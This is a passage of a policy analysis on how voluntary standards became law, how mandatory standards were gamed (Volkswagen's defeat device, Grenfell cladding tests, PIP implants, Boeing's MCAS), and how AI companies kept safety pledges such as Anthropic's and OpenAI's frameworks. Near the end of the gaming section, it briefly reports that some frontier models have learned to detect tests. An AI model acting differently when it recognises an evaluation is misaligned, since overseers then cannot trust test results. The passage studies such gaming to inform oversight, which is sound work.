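The main criticism of this arrangement is that drafting takes too long. John Moot, in *A Modest Proposal for Reforms of the FERC's Reliability and Enforcement Programs*, recommended changes to help it produce timely standards on priority matters. Mitchell, chief of staff at one of the regional bodies, likewise writes in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* that drafting can be lengthy and have difficulty keeping up with new risks.

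Freezing temperatures disabled power stations in the American Southwest in February 2011, and federal investigators recommended better winter preparation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) responded with voluntary guidance. Its first binding standards on cold-weather preparation took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the 2011 failures and two years after a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans.

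In December 2024, FERC ordered NERC to propose ways of measuring its performance, and suggested measuring the time taken to develop a standard. NERC replied in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) that projects varied too much for a measure based on time. It proposed instead to count how often draft standards won their ballots and how many votes they gained between ballots.

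NERC's objection is reasonable, since a technical overhaul should take longer than a small correction. But the metric it proposes instead tracks whether the industry likes a standard. A draft that required almost nothing of power companies could pass on the first ballot and count as more successful than a demanding one that needed three. FERC can still reject the weak draft, so this metric would not by itself weaken the law.

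In February 2026, NERC's board approved reforms to the process for drafting standards, including a twice-yearly review of priorities, according to Mitchell's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. The reforms are too recent to have a track record.

### Thirteen British guidelines become three

The British government's *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (DCMS, 2018) was a voluntary standard for connected devices such as baby monitors, doorbells and smart speakers. The first of its thirteen guidelines was that manufacturers should stop using default passwords like "admin", which let an attacker who knew one device's password break into thousands of others.

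The code of practice for consumer IoT security was meant to be easy to follow. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018), a blog post about the draft, said that the draft contained "nothing truly ground-breaking" and that many of its measures were not difficult. ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the code into a more detailed technical standard, EN 303 645, published in June 2020.

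By then the government had decided that manufacturers were adopting the code too slowly. It consulted on a law in May 2019, seven months after publishing the code, and announced firm plans in January 2020. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reports that the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, was arguing for mandatory rules, citing a survey that found most manufacturers gave security researchers no way to contact them.

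Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover only the first three of the thirteen guidelines:

| Guideline in the 2018 code | Legal duty since April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Use no default passwords | Give each device a unique password or let the user set one |
| Have a policy for receiving reports of security flaws | Publish a contact for reports, and say when the sender will get a reply and updates |
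| Keep software updated | Publish the minimum period during which the device will get security updates |

The third duty is much weaker than the guideline it is based on. The code recommended that manufacturers keep devices updated, but the law only requires them to state how long they will do so and sets no minimum. A manufacturer that promises one month of updates has complied, although customers can at least see the promise before they buy.

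The other ten guidelines remain voluntary. They include encrypting communications, storing passwords securely and making it easy for owners to delete their data. Other laws protect personal data, so leaving ten of the thirteen voluntary is less of a loss than it might appear. There was also a practical argument for starting with three, since the code had listed them as priorities and an official can check a password or a web page far more easily than a device's internal software.

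The manufacturer supplies a statement of compliance, and nobody approves the device before it goes on sale. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can investigate afterwards. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### Eight years of surveys

One of the three duties has an unusually long record. Since 2018 the security firm Copper Horse has checked manufacturers' websites worldwide for vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report a security flaw. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the full series of results.

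| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Government published the voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Government consulted on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI published EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Government introduced the bill |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passed the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Researchers greatly expanded the sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The Act took effect |
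| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year after the Act took effect |

Much of the jump of almost 12 percentage points in 2024 may come from a change in the sample rather than from the law. Panesar and colleagues had added many manufacturers in 2023, which probably lowered that year's figure. The share rose by an average of 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. The researchers found no acceleration and called this concerning.

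The stricter test gives better evidence that the law had an effect. To pass, a manufacturer must also say how quickly it will respond, which the Act requires and older policies often left out. The share passing more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 21 per cent, and reached 28 per cent in 2025. That year, 34 manufacturers moved up a category and five moved down. Twenty of the 34 went from having no policy to passing both parts of the test, as one would expect if they were writing policies to satisfy the Act. Some of the new policies named the Act.

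The survey covers manufacturers worldwide, including some that may not sell in Britain, so it probably understates the effect there. A separate check of popular products found that 86 per cent of the manufacturers stocked by British retailers had a policy in 2025, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. But the American figure rose much more, from 45 to 77 per cent, without a comparable law. Global companies may have written one policy for every market. The researchers also began to count only the top 15 manufacturers at each shop, which cut the number checked at Walmart from 29 to 15 and probably removed some obscure brands.

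A company can easily publish a policy on handling reports of flaws without changing anything else. Weber, which makes internet-connected barbecues, seems to have adopted its policy because of laws like the British one. It handled only 33 per cent of reports within the times recommended by the platform that hosts its policy. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, managed 11 per cent. Some reports may have concerned flaws that take months to fix, so a slow response does not prove neglect. The researchers found some other new policies in the legal section of a website, and others only through a search engine. The link printed in Tefal's product manuals led to an error page.

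The series therefore measures whether manufacturers publish a policy, not whether they fix flaws or sell safer devices. David Rogers, who runs Copper Horse, helped write the 2018 code and has an interest in its success, but the firm publishes its data for anyone to check.

Copper Horse also tracks 48 makers of connected equipment for businesses, and 92 per cent of them had a policy. Business customers often employ people who ask about security before buying, while parents buying a baby monitor usually don't know enough to ask. This suggests that a market can enforce a standard when buyers are well informed.

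The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require disclosure policies by the end of 2027. Panesar and colleagues complain that a draft of the supporting standard would let manufacturers receive reports through an ordinary customer-service address, which they say has been disastrous for researchers. The draft would also require a coordinator for reports only "where appropriate". Wording like this can make a legal duty weaker than the voluntary practice it replaces, even when the legislature has not removed anything.

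### Boilers and the engineers' code

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911. A manufacturer could then build a boiler that was legal in one state and illegal in another.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a uniform boiler code and published the first edition a few years later. ASME had no power to impose the code, but one state after another wrote it into law. Some legal rules already existed before the code, and manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single text.

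The checks are also more physical than in the other two cases. Inspectors with official credentials examine boilers during construction and again in use, and many work for insurance companies, which would have to pay for an explosion. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although better steel and the spread of electric motors also helped.

### What turned each standard into law

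| | Electricity | Connected devices | Boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A huge blackout, with draft laws ready | Slow uptake of the voluntary code | Fatal explosions, then conflicting state rules |
| What the law left out | Little, and FERC ordered many standards strengthened | Ten guidelines, and most of the one on updates | Little, where a state adopted the whole code |
| Who writes the text | An industry body, with FERC's approval | Government | An engineers' society |
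| What officials or inspectors check | Records and operations | Mainly passwords and published information | The boiler itself |

Britain legislated without a disaster of its own, though a disaster can speed up legislation. It had repeated measurements showing that most manufacturers were ignoring basic advice that was cheap to follow. Similar measurements are possible for AI because anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, although a published framework may have no more effect than a disclosure policy that nobody reads.

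The 2003 blackout also had advantages over other disasters as a trigger for binding rules. Investigators could name the rules that companies had broken, which made it hard to argue that the voluntary system was working. Members of Congress had been drafting bills since the late 1990s. Many people in the industry supported binding rules, and they had good reason to, because one careless utility could black out its careful neighbours. One AI developer's failure can damage the reputation of the others, so a careful developer has a similar but weaker reason to want its rivals bound.

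Who drafts a standard seems to matter less than whether a public authority can reject a bad draft. NERC and ASME both kept control of drafting, but FERC can reject NERC's standards and a state can decline to adopt ASME's. The British government wrote the code itself and still ended up with a narrow law. If the industry-funded AI body that Demis Hassabis proposed followed NERC's path, the main concern would be its voluntary stage, since NERC's lasted 37 years.

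### Failures that produced no law

This section covers only standards that became law, which makes that step look more natural than it is. A 1977 blackout cut off power to 9 million people in New York City, and one in August 1996 affected 7.5 million people across the West. Lines touching trees contributed to both, as they did in 2003. Investigators wrote reports and recommendations each time, but Congress did not make the standards binding. The 2003 blackout was followed by a law within two years, but the earlier ones show that a large failure does not always have that result.

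Other voluntary standards fail without causing a blackout or an explosion. If a weak standard lets thousands of cameras leak their owners' recordings, many victims will never find out, and no commission will investigate. Governments also abandon plans for binding rules, as Australia did with its AI guardrails. Some voluntary standards may work well enough that nobody proposes a law. To estimate how often failure leads to legislation, a researcher would have to start with a list of voluntary standards and follow each one, including those that never made the news.

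## Histories of mandatory standards that were gamed

In four well-documented cases of gaming, the law required diesel cars to run cleanly, the walls of tall buildings to resist fire, breast implants to contain approved materials, and airliners to be safe. The products failed these requirements but passed the checks. Inquiries, courts and legislators later reconstructed how this happened, often from the companies' emails.

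### Volkswagen's test mode

The US Clean Air Act bars manufacturers from selling new cars without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Limits on emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and help form smog, became much stricter for 2007 models.

To get a certificate, the manufacturer tests the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. It sends the EPA the results and a description of any feature that changes how the emission controls work. The agency refuses to certify a car with a "defeat device", a feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason such as protecting the engine.

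When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it agreed a statement of facts with the Department of Justice. Supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US emissions limit and attract enough American buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing the published test. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. In larger cars, similar software limited use of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, because a bigger tank would have taken up boot space. Some engineers objected, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

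By 2012 some of the Volkswagen cars were breaking down. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising a test by having it monitor the steering wheel, which nobody turns in the laboratory. The company added this feature to cars it had already sold, and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

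In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit. After the results came out in 2014, California's air regulator questioned the company for more than a year and got a series of false technical explanations. The inquiry progressed after regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told a Californian official that the cars behaved differently on the test rollers. The company admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

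Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, the Department of Justice announced. The company also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. Volkswagen proposed candidates, but the government chose the monitor, and the company could not hire the monitor's firm for two years afterwards.

According to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, the EPA responded by adding tests designed to find defeat devices and declined to tell manufacturers what those tests would be. The European Union, where Volkswagen had sold far more of the cars, went further by also requiring new models, from September 2017, to pass a test on public roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust.

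Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxides from diesel cars approved under the European road test than from the previous generation. Carmakers do not control these sensors, so their readings are the best evidence of a successful repair in any of the four cases. Exhaust technology was improving anyway, but carmakers had less reason to use it fully when only the laboratory result counted. The road test counts only driving within set ranges of temperature, altitude and speed, so a manufacturer could still design a car to be clean mainly within those ranges.

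### Fire tests before Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". For buildings over 18 metres, official guidance called for either insulation that barely burns or a wall design that had passed a large-scale test, in which a fire burns at the foot of a full mock-up of the wall.

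Builders and local inspectors rarely saw the test data. They relied on reports from testing laboratories and on certificates from private bodies such as the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which manufacturers paid to assess their products.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers. Arconic made the tower's cladding panels from thin aluminium sheets around a core of flammable plastic. Builders could rivet the panels flat or have them folded into hanging trays called cassettes. Arconic knew from 2005 that cassettes performed far worse in fire tests, but did not tell the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which issued a certificate in January 2008 that did not warn of the difference. Arconic sent the certificate in 2014 to Grenfell's cladding contractor, and the panels were installed on the tower as cassettes.

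Celotex made most of the insulation. A wall containing its product failed the large fire test in early 2014. For a second test that May, Celotex put fire-resistant boards at critical points in the mock-up, and the wall passed. The test report left out the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres. The Inquiry concluded that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, was complicit.

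A third manufacturer, Kingspan, relied for years on a successful 2005 test that had covered only one wall design, even though it had since changed the product. Later tests of walls with the new version were disastrous, but Kingspan kept selling it for tall buildings.

The full story came out only because the fire led to a public inquiry with the power to demand internal documents. Officials had received an earlier warning in 2001, when cladding with the same kind of core burned violently in a test the government had commissioned, but they neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

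The Inquiry found that Arconic and Kingspan were able to mislead buyers largely because the certifiers were incompetent. It also found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously, a conflict that Gujarat's pollution auditors also faced. The Inquiry had no power to convict anyone, and prosecutors had not charged anyone over the tower's refurbishment by the time it reported.

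In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. Manufacturers can no longer get a combustible product approved for these walls by designing a favourable mock-up. The ban still depends on laboratory tests of whether a material burns, but these are harder to manipulate than a test of a whole wall. Lower buildings and other products still rely on the older mix of tests and certificates.

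The Inquiry also recommended a single construction regulator that would issue product certificates itself. The government accepted a single regulator but did not want it to issue certificates, because a body that both certified and policed products would have its own conflict of interest. That concern is fair, but the decision leaves manufacturers paying private certifiers. The ban has kept cladding like Grenfell's off new towers, but there is little evidence yet about whether product testing has become more honest.

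### The wrong gel in PIP's implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants under a European law that required an outside body to certify its design documents and quality system. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The approved design specified a medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many implants with an industrial-grade gel that cost a seventh as much, according to Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017).

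According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the breast implant factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. The company has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The head of the certifiers' trade association told Clinica (2015) that the law did not require certifiers to focus on detecting deliberate fraud, and that audits took two or three days a year.

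According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant*, PIP showed the auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that all named the approved gel, and hid any evidence of the unapproved one. TÜV Rheinland was the certifier, so it has an interest in making the deception sound sophisticated. But a French court did convict PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

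PIP bought far too little of the approved gel from its supplier for the number of implants it sold. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that France's supreme court later faulted the certifier for not reviewing PIP's purchase records, which might have revealed the mismatch.

The fraud came to light through the patients. Reports of problems with the implants increased, PIP gave inconsistent answers, and French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reported that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants by then.

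PIP became insolvent, so many of the women sued the certifier. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and another court ordered it in 2017 to pay 20,000 women a provisional €3,000 each. The EU Court of Justice ruled that year that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to investigate further only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A certifier that checked little was therefore less likely to find evidence that would require it to investigate further.

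The case heavily influenced the EU's new medical device law, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Since May 2021, certifiers have had to make at least one unannounced visit to each manufacturer every five years and test samples of its products. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made.

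These changes address PIP's methods, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier. With one surprise visit every five years, a company that cheats for a single year also has up to an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. The new law overloaded the certifiers, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until as late as 2028 to comply. A lack of new scandals on PIP's scale would prove little this soon, because PIP deceived its certifier for years.

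### Boeing employees as regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before it carries passengers in the United States. The agency does not have the staff to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to "authorised representatives", who are permitted to act for the FAA but are still employed and paid by the manufacturer.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how the plane handled. The company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

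In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to the FAA. According to the meeting's minutes, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so the employees planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that an authorised representative agreed to this plan.

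In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

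In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions about the system. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the representatives enough independence, and that the FAA did not fully understand the company's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

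The danger became public when two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial. In November 2025 a judge granted the government's request to dismiss a charge of conspiracy to defraud against the company. Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures in return for the dismissal. The judge wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal, but concluded that he could not refuse the request. The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune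 (2025) reported, whereas the government chose Volkswagen's monitor. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge by the victims' families.

Congress changed the certification rules in 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and the agency can fine companies more for pressuring authorised representatives. The inspector general's office made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open, including an update to the rule for adding new technology to old designs.

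Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests to decide whether the repaired aircraft could fly again.

The FAA had also taken over the final safety check of each new 737 MAX in 2019. From September 2025 Boeing and the agency did these checks in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the agency handed them back to Boeing because their findings were similar, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. This is a sensible way to test delegated inspectors, much like the random rechecks in Gujarat. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, so they had extra reason to be careful. The comparison also tested only whether they could check a finished aircraft against an approved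 design, and MCAS was part of the approved design.

Replacing company staff with officials does not fully solve the problem either. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not refitted its bolts. The FAA was doing the final checks on every 737 MAX at the time, but the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing.

### Fraud and weak delegation

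The four cases involve different forms of gaming, and some were clearly fraud while others depended more on careless or conflicted checking.

| Case | Main form of gaming | Fraud or weak delegation? | Main weakness in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Optimising for the test | Fraud, which the company admitted | A published test that the manufacturer ran itself |
| Grenfell products | Optimising for the test and withholding results | Both: dishonest manufacturers and incompetent certifiers | Certifiers that depended on manufacturers for business |
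| PIP | Paper compliance, using false records | Mainly fraud, which a shallow audit missed | Announced visits that concentrated on documents |
| Boeing | Keeping MCAS out of the "new function" category and withholding results | Both, but mainly weak delegation | Company staff acting for a regulator that did not understand the system |

Prosecutors can punish fraud once someone discovers it, but they can do much less about weak delegation, because the people involved may have followed the rules. The House committee accepted that in some cases the authorised representatives broke no FAA rule by staying silent. The useful response was to change the rules to require manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

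Larger penalties might have helped a little. At the time, American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each car with a defeat device, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. Volkswagen's staff explained the possible fines to a supervisor in April 2014, and supervisors still chose to hide the device. By then, confessing would have brought immediate fines, while hiding the device might have avoided them. A high penalty may deter a company from starting to cheat, but it also makes a company that has already cheated more reluctant to confess.

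The threat to withhold approval worked better because it did not require proof of fraud. California's regulator only had to say it was not satisfied, and Volkswagen could not sell its new models until the regulator was. California's SB 53 gives no official this power over AI models.

In each case, a fairly cheap check could have found the problem. Somebody could have driven the car on a road, compared the mock-up wall with the one in the report, added up the gel purchases, or asked Boeing for its simulator results. An AI auditor could use similar methods, such as comparing a developer's computing records with the number of safety tests it claims to have run, since those tests take computing power. Checks on AI models also need to be hard to recognise as tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write their detection software deliberately, but some frontier models have learned to detect tests even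 though nobody intended them to.

### Are scandals a fair sample?

These four scandals cannot show that binding standards usually fail, because inquiry reports don't cover companies that considered cheating and decided against it. Nor can they show that delegation always fails. The inspector general's office notes that the FAA has historically maintained an excellent safety record, and the agency delegated work to manufacturers for most of that time. The scandals do show that companies have exploited particular weaknesses.

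The sample also leaves out undiscovered gaming. Volkswagen sold cars with the software for about seven years and might have continued if a university had not tested two of them. Celotex's extra boards could have remained secret without the Grenfell fire. The number of known scandals could therefore make gaming seem more or less common than it is.

A better estimate requires testing ordinary products as well as suspicious ones. After the Volkswagen scandal, Britain's transport department tested 37 popular diesel models. It found no sign of Volkswagen's kind of software in other companies' cars, but on the road, the models built to the newest standard emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Cars that were clean mainly in the laboratory were therefore normal in this sample, even though outright fraud was rare. The gap between official and real fuel consumption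 similarly grew at every carmaker.

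## How AI companies kept their voluntary safety pledges

Scoring every company that made the same pledge gives a fairer sample than studying scandals. Several research teams have done this for the safety pledges AI companies have made since 2023.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share safety information with governments and each other, protect model weights from theft, and label AI-generated sound and images.

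In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the companies' promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Two researchers independently looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

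The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues doubted that time explained the gap. They suspected that the commitments suited the first group's business better, since some later signatories barely developed models of their own.

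Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But the researchers gave a point only when a company's own public documents showed that it had acted. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The 53 per cent is therefore the share of promises that outsiders could confirm, and companies may have kept more.

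Some scores were too generous. Companies that make no audio or images still passed the questions on labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents detection of child sexual abuse material. The study also can't show how much of this work companies would have done without the pledge.

The White House had not set up a way to check companies' progress. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments and suggested that, six months after signing, companies report publicly on what they had done.

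### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases.

Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026.

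The other 12 companies kept this promise, but their frameworks committed them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Many commitments were also too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews when the paper appeared.

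### Two wider indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their training data, computing power, safety tests and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

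The fall partly reflects changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the evidence themselves for six companies, most of which had not submitted a report. Most of the companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower. Meta fell by 29 points, OpenAI by 14 and Amazon by only 2, though the new questions affected these comparisons too.

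Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence that companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't rule out that a model did well because the questions were in its training data.

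The other index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

These grades are expert opinions about safety in general, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. One indicator is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which has little to do with keeping promises. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. This finding is easier to check, because the companies' published frameworks show what some of them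 changed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied safeguards to capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

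Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed this pledge. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and concern models capable of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were in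 a close race with one careless rival, which is when a pause would set it back most.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state attackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

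The policy's main argument is that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. An executive told Time magazine that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. It also sets public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". About once a year, it will hire an outsider to check whether it followed its main procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

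Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers, according to its update page (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made some of its safeguards conditional on what its rivals did. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* states that if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk.

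OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on the exception. The company would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement would make it harder to use the exception quietly. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions, and the last would require little if the rival had almost no safeguards.

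In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's risks because it decided that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have received some further training. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that the company had updated the framework.

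### The first model at OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI kept a strict rule for models that reach Critical, its highest level of danger. It would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards for such a model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the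 Critical level. It later released Astra to the public with stronger protections, including stricter isolation during development, according to its *Safety overview*.

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the best example of a framework affecting a valuable product. The company announced a dangerous result about its own model and accepted a delay. The decision wasn't purely voluntary, because SB 53 had been in force since January and OpenAI may have worried about legal consequences. OpenAI also chose a slowdown rather than a halt, although at the time it had not yet confirmed that Astra was over the threshold.

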